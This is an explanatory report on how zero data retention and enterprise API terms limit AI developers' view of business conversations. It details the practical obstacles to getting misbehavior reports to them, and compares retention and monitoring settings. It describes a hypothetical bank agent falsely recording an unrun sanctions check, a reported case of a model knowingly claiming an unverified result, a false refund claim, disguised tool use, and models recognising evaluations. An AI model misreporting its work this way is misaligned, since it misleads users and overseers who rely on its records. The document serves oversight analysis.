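# Zero data retention and enterprise API terms: how they limit reports of AI misbehavior

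## Who can see a conversation when a business uses an AI model

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the company that runs an AI model keeps no copy of a business customer's inputs or the model's outputs after processing each request, with a few listed exceptions. Businesses ask for ZDR to protect confidential material, but it also prevents the company running the model from seeing most of how the model behaves when that customer uses it.

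Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, to open accounts for small firms. The bank built the agent on another company's model, under zero data retention (ZDR). For each applicant, the agent must query a sanctions database and record the result in the file. One day the database does not respond, and the agent writes "sanctions check: passed" without having run the check. Who could find out that the entry is false?

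The bank is hypothetical, but OpenAI has seen very similar conduct in its own work. The system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol changed an internal research draft to claim that an equation had a computed and verified result. OpenAI describes the claim as knowingly false. When challenged, the model found that the script simply assigned the expected value. OpenAI adds that the absolute rate of such conduct is low. It learned of this case because the work took place inside the company, where an automated monitor checks agents' sessions for such conduct, whereas nobody at OpenAI reads the bank's sessions.

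### The parties and the kinds of access

The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and serves it or licenses it to others. The deployer is the business that builds the model into its product or internal work, in this case the bank. The end user is anyone who uses or is affected by what the deployer has built. Here that includes both the clerk who reads the file and the applicant, who may not know that a model was involved. A cloud company may act as an intermediary between developer and deployer, running the model on its own machines and billing the bank.

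The bank's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. It sends the agent's instructions, the applicant's documents and a list of available tools, all as text. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the output is a request to search the sanctions database, the bank's software runs the query and includes the result in its next request to the model. This continues until the model returns a message that the task is finished.

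The machines running the model must therefore process every word of the exchange, even under ZDR. But the developer doesn't keep a copy, so its staff can't look at the exchange later. The full transcript, which includes instructions, messages, tool calls and their results, also passes through the bank's own systems, whether or not anybody there saves it. The finished file shows only the word "passed", but the false entry would be easy to spot in the transcript because no database query appears before that word.

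Direct API access is one of several ways to use a model, and they differ in who holds the conversation. In a consumer chat app, the developer runs both the interface and the model, so it can place a feedback button beside each answer and study conversations where the user's settings allow it. A business chat subscription looks nearly the same to the employee, but the employer is the customer and negotiates the terms. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organizations can set how long OpenAI keeps their data and can opt for ZDR on the API platform.

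With direct API access, the deployer builds the interface, and the clerk may never learn which developer's model it uses. ZDR is most typical of this arrangement, but Anthropic also extends it to Claude Code, its coding agent, on Enterprise plans. A developer can therefore lack transcripts even from an agent it designed.

Using a model through a cloud provider can also prevent its developer from seeing conversations. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that Amazon staff operate, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs, or customers' prompts and the model's replies. A bank on Bedrock could therefore keep its conversations from the developer without asking the developer for ZDR. For certain models, however, AWS requires a setting that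 lets it share customers' data with the developer, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude models for which Anthropic requires 30 days' retention by default on every platform, including clouds.

### Misbehavior is not misuse

Misbehavior is conduct by the model that its developer and deployer did not intend, such as deceiving a user, faking a result or exceeding its instructions. Misuse is a person using the model for a harmful or forbidden purpose. Sheahan (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. She had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the assistant had let the user down. They found one conversation containing a polished message that asked another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan writes that if the user meant to mislead someone with the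 message, OpenAI would treat this as human misuse and might act against the user's account.

Misbehavior by a model can be hard to separate from misuse by a deployer. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to go along with some system prompts (a deployer's standing instructions) that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. This is closer to misuse, because the deployer wants the false claims even if the developer does not, and such a deployer is unlikely to report them.

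The distinction matters because developers built most of their monitoring of business traffic to catch customers who break the rules. OpenAI says it needs its abuse monitoring logs, which temporarily store prompts, outputs and classifier results, to enforce its usage policies and mitigate harmful uses of AI. Anthropic says it retains data for Covered Models because some forms of misuse can be detected only across many requests, and its automated systems then look for harmful content. When a customer has ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, automated filters that sort traffic into acceptable and suspect, to enforce its usage policy.

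The bank's agent would probably pass all of these checks. Nobody asked it for anything forbidden, and an agent that had actually run the sanctions check would also write "Sanctions check: passed", so a filter that looks for harmful content has nothing to flag.

When a model misbehaves, the customer is also an injured party and very likely the best witness, and the remedy is to change the model, whereas in a misuse case the developer is watching the customer and can close the account on its own. The standard terms fit misuse better. For example, OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, a duty that covers the users' conduct rather than the model's.

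One exception is that OpenAI now runs automated checks on the conduct of agents that use its Astra models. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system examines whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly in consequential contexts, such as accessing sensitive data, transferring it or making destructive changes. These examples do not include an invented entry in a bank's file, although the wording does not exclude it. The system does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of the interfaces in OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that, for ZDR traffic, the company cannot explain in detail what the system detected and recommends that the customer review the work the agent has already done. The bank would therefore have to investigate the problem itself, even when the system detects it.

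### What a misbehavior report needs

A misbehavior report is an account of misbehavior, sent to someone who can act on it, with enough of the record to check it. A reporting channel is any way for such a report to reach the developer, from a feedback button to an account manager. Reporting works only if someone notices the misbehavior, a transcript is kept, a channel exists, and someone who can act on the report reads it.

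Whether users notice a failure depends a good deal on what kind it is. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT said it would work in the background and gave delivery times, and the user waited for hours before it said that it could not do the work. In another, a user ran a spreadsheet macro that the model had written, and it deleted all of their data. Users would soon notice either of these failures. But Sheahan also reports misalignments that appeared to be imperceptible to the users themselves, and the bank's false entry is similar. The account opens on time, and the omission comes to light only if an auditor compares the files with the database's own query log or the applicant turns out to be on the sanctions list.

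If the auditor does find the gap, the model may have invented the result. But the bank's software may instead have dropped a failed tool call and passed the model an empty reply that looked like a clean one, or the database may have answered the query and failed to log it. Only the transcript can show which of these happened. Under ZDR the developer has no transcript to provide, so the answer depends on whether the bank kept its own. Ordinary retention might not help either, because OpenAI generally keeps its abuse monitoring logs for no more than 30 days and an audit may come months later. OpenAI tells customers to preserve the request identifiers, tool calls and application records when its monitor has stopped an agent, but the bank's agent triggered no alarm, so nothing would have prompted anyone to preserve them.

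Developers can most easily provide a way to report misbehavior inside their own products. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic pointed users to a feedback command in Claude Code and a thumbs-down button in its chat app. The statement concerned requests that the safety filters had blocked by mistake, but users could presumably complain about the model's conduct the same way. The bank's clerk has neither option, because an API is a connection between programs and comes with no button. If the bank builds one, complaints go to the bank, and an employee there must choose to pass them on. If the bank bought its access through a cloud company, the obvious place to send them is that company's support desk, but the cloud company did not train the model.

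It also matters who reads the message, because a salesperson or support agent can apologize for a false sanctions entry but cannot retrain the model. The whole process works in consumer chat, at least for factual errors. OpenAI tests its new models on de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users flagged as containing mistakes, and it found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged mistakes significantly less often than its predecessor. For that to happen, a user had to notice the mistake, the conversation had to be retained, the product had to offer a way to flag it, and the people who evaluate models had to use the result. The bank's case could fail at each of these steps.

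### Why developers want the record and businesses withhold it

Developers want such reports because, as Sheahan puts it, there is a limit to what they can learn in a lab before release. Some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for such failures using real conversations. Researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the new model write its own, so that they can check for faults before release. Across about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI identified one new kind of misalignment, which it named "calculator hacking". The model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI concludes that automated auditing of the simulated conversations would have caught this before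 release, whereas narrower tests might never have prompted it. Like the bank's agent, the model did one thing and reported another.

A second advantage of real conversations over tests is that models often recognize tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as evaluations almost 100 percent of the time, compared with 5.4 percent for real traffic. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, the developer learns little about how it will behave in real use. In September, OpenAI also amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to concede that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

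However, the 1.3 million real conversations came from ChatGPT users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For agents, OpenAI used 120,000 sessions from its own employees. Neither group includes anyone like the bank. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI cautions that results from internal traffic do not directly measure safety in external use, because the two kinds of traffic differ.

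Businesses have good reasons to keep their conversations from the model's developer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research as material its customers handle. These customers must meet regulatory obligations, and they could lose their competitive position and their clients' trust if this material leaked. If the developer keeps a copy, thieves also have one more copy to steal. When Anthropic's retention rule reached Bedrock, cloud security researcher Chris Farris complained that the service's entire value had been its neutral position between companies and model providers (InfoQ, 2026). Developers disagree about how much they need to keep. Anthropic has a 30-day rule, while OpenAI plans to rely on automated checks and retain nothing (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety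 system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

The bank's agent is both agentic and high-stakes, the two categories of use where a missing report would matter most. In agentic use, the model takes a series of actions with tools. In high-stakes use, an error or a misaligned action could seriously harm people, money, infrastructure or legal rights. The share of traffic under ZDR does not measure how much agentic and high-stakes use lacks one or more of the four things a report needs. A bank with ZDR can still get a report through if it has good logs and a named contact at the developer. A bank on default terms cannot report a problem if nobody there notices that the check did not run.

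## Working out what the developer can see under a given contract

Suppose the bank's compliance officer asks whether the model's developer could ever discover the false sanctions entry without the bank's help. Knowing that the bank has ZDR isn't enough to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer an arrangement with that name, but they treat a flagged conversation differently, and at either company a single product feature can put a copy back on the developer's servers. Five questions will produce an answer for any deployment:

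1. Does anyone store the content, and if so, where and for how long?
2. Does software scan it?
3. What is the scan meant to find?
4. May a person at the developer read it, and when?
5. Which features or models fall outside the agreement?

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, offers a shorter list for anyone sending private data to an AI service: where the provider stores the data, how long it keeps the data, and what it will do with the data, such as training on it or showing it to people. The list works well for privacy, but for misbehavior the last item needs to be split into separate questions, because a developer can store and scan a conversation without ever learning that the model lied in it.

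### Training, storage and reading are separate matters

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some customer data that they do not train on, though a company told "we do not train on your data" may conclude that they keep none. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it logs that data for up to 30 days. Its list of API endpoints, the addresses to which software sends different kinds of request, shows "No" for training in every row and 30 days for abuse monitoring in most. Anthropic's *API and data retention* promises never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission, which would be unnecessary if Anthropic retained nothing.

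A developer can store a conversation without anyone there reading it for signs of misbehavior. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for certain Claude models, which it calls Covered Models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its staff can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example when an automated system has flagged it for potential harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

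Anthropic also hopes to find best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. Its other examples are state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which may become visible only across many requests. A bank agent that writes "passed" beside a check it never ran looks like none of these, so Anthropic could hold the complete transcript for 30 days and then delete it without anyone having opened it.

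### OpenAI's six settings

A new API customer starts on the default terms, which let OpenAI keep abuse monitoring logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party. Some features also save the data they need to work, which OpenAI calls application state. The Responses API, which many agents use, saves each response for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI can therefore hold two copies of a default customer's data, one for enforcing its rules and one for running the product. OpenAI describes exemption from human review as a special term of other settings, so a default customer should assume that staff can read the logs when enforcing the usage policies.

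Customers who get OpenAI's approval can choose between Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR. Both keep the customer's content out of the abuse monitoring logs. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, product features still save application state as usual, whereas under ZDR, OpenAI overrides any instruction to store a response from the Responses or Chat Completions interfaces. If a company chose Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI may therefore still hold a month of its agent sessions, even if the company believes it has "turned off logging".

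Software scans the traffic under ZDR as well. OpenAI says that its existing safety systems evaluate each interaction individually and that its staff cannot review the content. The exception is images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps those for manual review under all these settings because the law requires it to report apparent cases.

ZDR with Private Safety Processing (PSP) extends the automated checks across related requests. The customer has to set up storage it controls, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's example of what it wants PSP to catch is an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop, which is misbehavior by the model rather than the customer. PSP is still new, and its rollout began in September, according to the Russian-language news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов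 прямо во время обработки* (2026).

OpenAI can impose the two remaining settings on a customer that already has ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. It reserves the right, after notifying a customer in writing, to declare particular models ineligible for those arrangements for that customer. The bank therefore needs to check its correspondence with OpenAI as well as its contract.

Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, is the milder of the two. OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and nobody at the company may review it unless the law requires it. OpenAI says that for Responses and the related Decisions interface, it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests. A customer under this setting can't count on OpenAI having a copy of any particular session.

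Safety Retention is for cases where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Staff may then read a customer's content, but only if classifiers have marked it as potentially breaking the usage policies or the customer's agreement. It is the only restricted setting that lets OpenAI's staff read a customer's text in the normal course of business.

### Features and regions that change the answer at OpenAI

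ZDR covers only some of OpenAI's endpoints. Hosted agents, uploaded files, batches (bulk jobs that run in the background), stored conversations, fine-tuning jobs and searchable document stores are ineligible. Most of them keep data until the customer deletes it. A customer with ZDR can still use these features, but OpenAI warns that they may store application state even when ZDR is on.

If a bank runs an agent's loop on its own servers, sending each step to the Responses API and carrying out the tool calls itself, the arrangement is eligible for ZDR and leaves no transcript at OpenAI. If the bank has OpenAI host the agent instead, the session data stays on OpenAI's servers until the bank deletes it. Two banks with the same contract could therefore differ in whether OpenAI has a record when an auditor asks what happened. The text doesn't enter the abuse monitoring logs in either case, so the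 hosted copy is mainly useful to a bank that already knows something went wrong.

Other traces are deleted too soon to help an investigation. When a customer runs a response in the background, OpenAI stores it for roughly ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. Audio output is kept for an hour. Prompt caching, which saves the model from reprocessing the same text, may leave encrypted intermediate calculations on the processing machine for up to 24 hours. If the agent calls a tool on another company's server, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the agent sends there.

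The two settings that OpenAI can impose cover fewer endpoints than ZDR. They apply to Chat Completions, Responses and Decisions, but not to the endpoints for images, embeddings (numerical representations of text used in search) or live speech, all of which can run under ZDR.

What OpenAI can see also depends on where it stores the customer's content. Before OpenAI will store content in a region outside the United States, the customer must get approval for restricted abuse monitoring and sign a retention amendment. For Europe, OpenAI accepts Modified Abuse Monitoring, ZDR, Private Retention with PSP or Safety Retention. For its other regions outside the United States, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, it lists the first two.

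A French insurer that wanted only European storage, and had no objection to OpenAI reading its logs, would still have to leave the default terms, and OpenAI would lose the ordinary log of that insurer's conversations. Demand for local handling is strong in some of the sectors where errors do the most harm. Mint's *OpenAI goes local in India, enables in-country GPT-6 Luna API inference* (2026) gives no figures, but it quotes OpenAI's head of enterprise in India, who said that some businesses there had delayed using AI in critical operations because they need their information processed within the country. OpenAI aimed the announcement at sectors such as financial services.

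### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic deletes ordinary API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. It makes exceptions for features with longer storage under the customer's control, separate agreements such as ZDR, enforcement of its usage policy, and legal requirements. In its developer documentation, Anthropic labels the ordinary setting "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". It also writes there that it does not retain prompts and outputs by default, which is easy to misread because the sentence comes from a passage about how much storage individual features need.

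If a classifier marks a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. When a user submits feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a bug report, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. Feedback can therefore preserve evidence that would otherwise be deleted within a month, although some feedback functions do not work under ZDR.

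Under its version of ZDR, Anthropic may keep classifier results, as well as the conversation itself where it needs to combat misuse or comply with the law. It may investigate a flagged session and keep it for up to two years. OpenAI, by contrast, says its staff do not see a ZDR customer's text even when a system flags it. This difference matters less for studying model behavior than it might seem to, because the conversations Anthropic keeps are those in which a classifier suspected a violation of the usage policy.

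Anthropic's ZDR also does not cover Claude for Excel, anything an employee types into the developer console, or the ordinary chat interfaces of the Team and Enterprise plans. It excludes Anthropic's hosted agents, sold as Claude Managed Agents, which keep session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Batch jobs and code that Claude runs on Anthropic's machines are excluded too. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from the code for up to 30.

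ZDR does not cover every tool an agent might use. Anthropic offers a connector that links Claude to servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, but the connector is not eligible for ZDR. If the bank's agent reached its sanctions database this way, Anthropic would retain that data under its standard policy. The bank would get no warning, because Anthropic does not block ineligible features for ZDR customers. Anthropic treats using such a feature as a choice to forgo ZDR for that data. Tools that run on the customer's own machines, including those for operating a computer or editing files, remain eligible.

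On Enterprise plans, ZDR for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a separate offering that Anthropic must enable. Anthropic then disables features that need stored prompts or responses. ZDR doesn't cover sessions that use a personal account or another organization's key. Without ZDR, transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines can be available through Anthropic's Compliance API, a tool for corporate oversight, and Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years by default. The API excludes local sessions that have ZDR.

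Anthropic offers "HIPAA readiness", named after the US health privacy law, as an alternative to ZDR for hospitals and other organizations that handle patient data. It requires safeguards such as encryption and access controls but allows Anthropic to retain the data. A hospital can't infer from the label that its data isn't stored, just as a company can't infer this from a promise not to train on its data.

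ZDR is not available for the most capable Claude models. Anthropic's list of these Covered Models now includes versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. A ZDR customer that wants to use Fable can turn on retention for one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep ZDR in the others. If it does not turn on retention, Anthropic's servers reject its requests to the model.

As a temporary exception to this rule, Anthropic is offering eligible customers ZDR with the Fable models for their own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may also extend the option to their business customers. Anthropic describes the option as a transition to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its system for running automated checks on records that customers can keep in their own cloud. By late November, it had opened a beta of EFS to business customers. Anthropic can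 withdraw the ZDR option, and its real-time classifiers still check traffic while the option is in place.

### When a cloud company sells the model

A business that buys Claude through a cloud company should first find out which company is the data processor, which handles the data on the customer's behalf and may not be the company that bills it. Amazon is the processor on Amazon Bedrock, but its customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is the processor and applies the same retention policy as on its own API. Google Cloud also sells both kinds, one that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the processor even though the customer has its account with Microsoft.

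For Bedrock and the Google-managed service, Anthropic refers customers to the cloud companies' own terms. AWS doesn't give model developers access to Bedrock's logs, so for most models Anthropic would see none of the bank's conversations there. Anthropic says that even for Covered Models, the retained data stays in Amazon's or Google's environment.

Who may look at the data depends on more than where it is stored. AWS has a data-sharing setting for certain models, so a bank using Bedrock needs to check the terms for the model it uses. On Foundry, customers set retention for each Azure subscription (the unit Microsoft uses to organize a customer's cloud services), so a customer with ZDR needs a separate subscription for the Covered Models.

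The table summarizes the terms OpenAI and Anthropic had published by late November 2026, and AWS's statement about access on Bedrock. An individual contract may differ.

| Arrangement | Stored where, and for how long | What the scan is meant to find | Who at the developer may read it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI: logs for up to 30 days, plus data saved by features | Breaches of usage policies | Staff enforcing the rules (inferred) | Files and hosted agents keep data until deletion |
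| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | No content in abuse logs; features may still save it | Breaches of usage policies | Nobody, from the abuse logs | Flagged images |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Not stored after processing | Misuse within one interaction; agent misconduct on Astra models | Nobody | Hosted agents, files, batches; flagged images |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | Patterns across interactions, including agents exceeding their authority | Nobody; staff see category and severity | Same as ZDR |
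| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI: encrypted logs of flagged content and a sample | Patterns across interactions | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Covers three endpoints; flagged images |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI: flagged content | Possible breaches of policy or contract | Staff, for flagged content | Covers three endpoints |
| Anthropic, standard API | Anthropic: up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Breaches of usage policy | Staff enforcing the rules (inferred) | Files keep data until deletion or expiry |
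| Anthropic, ZDR | Not stored after the response; flagged content up to 2 years | Breaches of usage policy | Staff investigating flagged content (inferred) | Managed Agents, files, batches, MCP connector, Covered Models |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days, on every platform | Harmful content and misuse across many requests | Approved reviewers, for example when content is flagged | Temporary ZDR with Fable for eligible customers |
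| Claude on Bedrock | Amazon, on its own terms | See Amazon's terms | Nobody at Anthropic, for most models | Covered Models; models with a data-sharing setting |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google, on its own terms | See Google's terms | See Google's terms | Covered Models |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed, or Claude Platform on AWS | Same as Anthropic's own API | Same as Anthropic's own API | Same as Anthropic's own API | ZDR on request |
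| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic is the processor; the customer sets retention by subscription | See the subscription's terms | See the subscription's terms | Covered Models need a subscription without ZDR |

A company can fall under several rows, so it has to answer the five questions for each deployment. At OpenAI, an administrator can set ZDR for the whole organization and then switch it off for one project. The data controls settings page shows which setting applies. Anthropic grants ZDR organization by organization, and a new organization under the same account does not inherit it. Customers can check the retention period in their privacy settings.

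### The bank's agent under ZDR

Suppose the bank runs its agent on its own servers, uses OpenAI's Responses API and has ZDR. The only lasting transcript is then whatever the bank saves. If the bank's software uploads applicants' documents through the files endpoint, OpenAI keeps them until the bank deletes them, but they would show only what the applicants submitted, not what the agent did.

OpenAI's software scans the requests and probably receives enough information to catch the false entry. With storage switched off, the bank's software has to resend the earlier steps of the session each time it asks the model to continue. The last request would then include the failed database query, or show that no query took place, and the model's reply would include the word "passed". But the scan checks for breaches of the usage policies, which doesn't require comparing the reply with the query record.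 If the bank uses an Astra model, OpenAI's separate monitor of agent conduct might make that comparison, although it focuses on more drastic actions.

No one at OpenAI is allowed to read the session. If a system raised an alert, staff would learn only the type of suspected problem and would have to ask the bank for the rest. The compliance officer can therefore conclude that OpenAI will almost certainly not discover the entry by itself.

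If the bank moved the agent to an older Claude model under ZDR, the result would be nearly the same, except that Anthropic could keep the session if a classifier flagged it. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic would hold the transcript for 30 days, scan it automatically for harmful content, and then delete it, unless the bank qualified for the temporary ZDR option. The bank might well qualify, since its own clerks use the agent, but the agent also handles applications from outside firms, so Anthropic would have to decide whether the agent counts as an internal application.

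### A start-up on default terms

Suppose a five-person start-up sells a customer service assistant to online shops. It signed up for OpenAI's API with a credit card and never discussed data retention with anyone. The assistant tries to issue a refund and the payment system returns an error, but the assistant tells the shopper that the money is on its way.

OpenAI probably has two copies of this exchange, one in the abuse monitoring log and one that the Responses API saved by default. If the start-up uses Chat Completions instead, OpenAI normally keeps only the log. Software has scanned the conversation, a polite exchange about a pair of shoes, for breaches of the usage policies and flagged nothing. Staff may be allowed to read it, but they have not been alerted to it. The start-up has read that OpenAI does not train on API data. If it takes this to mean that OpenAI has no record, it may never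 ask for one.

So on the afternoon of the false refund, OpenAI knows no more about the start-up's assistant than about the bank's agent. But if the shopper complains within a week and the start-up passes the complaint on, OpenAI may still be able to check it against its own copy of the conversation. After the 30 days, the start-up depends on its own records, just as the bank does, and a five-person company that never thought about retention may not have kept any.

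## Getting a misbehavior report from a business deployment to the developer

Three months after the bank's agent wrote the false sanctions entry, an internal auditor finds it. OpenAI has no transcript and raised no alert, so it will learn of the case only if the bank tells it. The auditor's message has to pass through several departments, and perhaps another company, before it reaches anyone who studies how the model behaves, and at each step someone has a sensible reason not to forward it.

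### Where reports get lost

Employees who notice a fault often don't report it. In *Providing Microsoft With Admin Initiated Copilot Feedback*, Posey (2025) says he thinks it very likely that most employees won't take the time to send feedback on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. Those who do, he adds, may leave out the details that would make it useful. This is a columnist's judgment and he gives no figures, but he has run IT for a hospital chain.

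The auditor writes to the bank's support desk, which sorts problems into outages, access requests and wrong data. The desk files this report as wrong data caused by an outage. That is true, but it omits that the agent claimed a result it did not have, which the developer would most want to know.

The bank's engineers then see that the sanctions database timed out. They make the software retry and block any account that lacks a query number from the database. The bank should make these fixes, but they leave it little reason to pursue the matter. The model hasn't changed, and another company's agent may do the same thing when a credit check or a laboratory system fails to respond.

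By this time the transcript may be gone, because engineers often log errors and response times without saving the full text of each request. Coding agents can leave a better record. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code saves session transcripts in plain text on the user's machine, but deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

If the transcript survives, the bank's lawyers may refuse to release it because it contains applicants' names, their directors' passport details and the bank's own screening rules. ZDR doesn't stop the bank from sharing the conversation voluntarily, though someone may claim it does. OpenAI expects customers to share conversations when they appeal a decision or support an investigation into abuse. The obstacle is the bank's duties to its applicants, which it can often meet by removing the confidential parts.

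The path is longer if the bank bought the agent from a software vendor. The vendor then holds the account with the developer, and the bank may not know which model version it was using. Some vendors collect ratings themselves. Raycast's *AI Feedback Control* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons on AI responses in Raycast, a productivity app. The icons are on by default, and an organization can remove them if it doesn't want to share feedback data. Raycast does not say there whether it passes ratings to the company that trained the model. A cloud company between the customer and the developer may see no fault, because the request arrived and the model answered it.

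The developer's support staff may see it the same way and suggest a clearer prompt. An account manager can forward the case but has to know which researchers want it, and those researchers have plenty of other work. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A false entry in one bank's file is unlikely to get priority over those.

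OpenAI has begun to organize how reports move within the company. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that it was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, describes a framework for tracking and reporting misalignment incidents, which OpenAI says will make its disclosures faster and more systematic. An account manager who receives the bank's case might now have somewhere to send it, but the bank still has to report it first.

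Security flaws are much easier to report to the developer. Rai describes how researchers at Hacktron AI, a start-up, got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository. They proved it by submitting a proposed code change. They reported the flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them, and OpenAI fixed them. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the current maximum for an exceptional critical finding. The Hacktron researchers had indisputable proof, a team assigned to receive it and the prospect of payment, none of which the bank's auditor has at the start.

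### Which business products have a feedback button

Several of the main workplace products have feedback buttons. These are usually switched on, but an administrator can often switch them off.

Anthropic's business chat plans have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains how owners can turn them off with a setting called "Rate chats". Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console* describes a similar switch for the website where programmers manage their API accounts. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* lists no feedback switch among the administrator's controls, though there could be one elsewhere.

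Microsoft 365 Copilot gives administrators finer control. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, a pane opens where they can describe what went right or wrong. Microsoft lists six policies that govern feedback, all on by default. One of them lets users attach log files and content samples, which can include the prompt and the response. If an administrator turns off only that policy, employees can still use the buttons to submit complaints, but the conversation won't be attached. If the buttons are missing, Microsoft tells employees that their IT administrator has most likely turned feedback off.

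US government customers can send Microsoft less information about problems with Copilot. By default, their users can only give a thumbs up or down or pick an issue from a list. An administrator can allow written comments, but Microsoft collects no prompts, responses or diagnostic logs from these customers under any setting. If a civil servant wrote that Copilot had invented a figure, Microsoft couldn't check the comment against the prompt or response.

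Microsoft also lets administrators report on an employee's behalf, which avoids several of the losses described above. According to Nalagath (2025), in *Enhanced data control while submitting Microsoft 365 Copilot feedback*, the administrator names up to five users, chooses a period within 30 days and collects up to 30 conversations. The administrator can then read each prompt and response, leave out the sensitive ones and submit the rest with a comment. Posey adds that administrators can upload their own log file if the collected one doesn't represent the problem.

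The drawback is that administrators can read their colleagues' prompts. A reader commenting on Nalagath's post compared it to IT going through someone's email and asked whether anything recorded such searches. Office 365 IT Pros' *The Open Nature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Diagnostic Logs* (2026) discusses the same concern. A company would be wise to tell its employees before using the tool. Another limitation is that the reports go to Microsoft, which built Copilot partly on models that other companies trained, so a report about the model's conduct may still have to be passed on to the company that trained it.

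Claude Code has two kinds of feedback that are easy to confuse. The feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code. It can also open an issue in a public repository, which a bank's programmers should avoid. A separate short survey asks how the session is going and records only the rating. Claude Code may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, it uploads the conversation and the raw session log. It removes API keys and other credentials it recognizes, but leaves source code and file contents unchanged.

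These routes are mostly unavailable under ZDR. Anthropic never shows the transcript question to organizations with ZDR. It also blocks features that need stored prompts, including the feedback command, which sends Anthropic a conversation to keep. A programmer who sees Claude Code falsely claim to have run a test therefore can't report it from inside the program.

Even without ZDR, the feedback command is off by default for customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS. The rating survey stays on, so these customers can tell Anthropic that a session went badly but can't use the command to show why.

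OpenAI also has a feedback button for programmers in the Playground, a web page for trying out its API models. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, the button is off by default and an organization's owner must enable it. A thumbs-down can then send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. OpenAI may use this data to train models, so it asks customers not to share confidential information. Accounts with zero data retention can't opt in.

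None of these buttons would help the bank's clerk, who needs one that the bank builds itself. Besides collecting a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a good button would save the whole session where the usual deletion schedule doesn't apply, record which entry the clerk doubts, and alert a named person who can tell a software fault from a model misreporting its work.

### Routes that do not depend on a button

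The bank can also write to one of the contacts in the table, which lists the main options. The entries for support desks and account managers describe what such staff usually handle, and the other entries follow the organizations' own descriptions.

| Route | What it covers | Does it work without a transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's support desk | Faults in the product, account problems | Yes, though support may be unable to investigate |
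| Account manager | Anything the customer raises | Yes |
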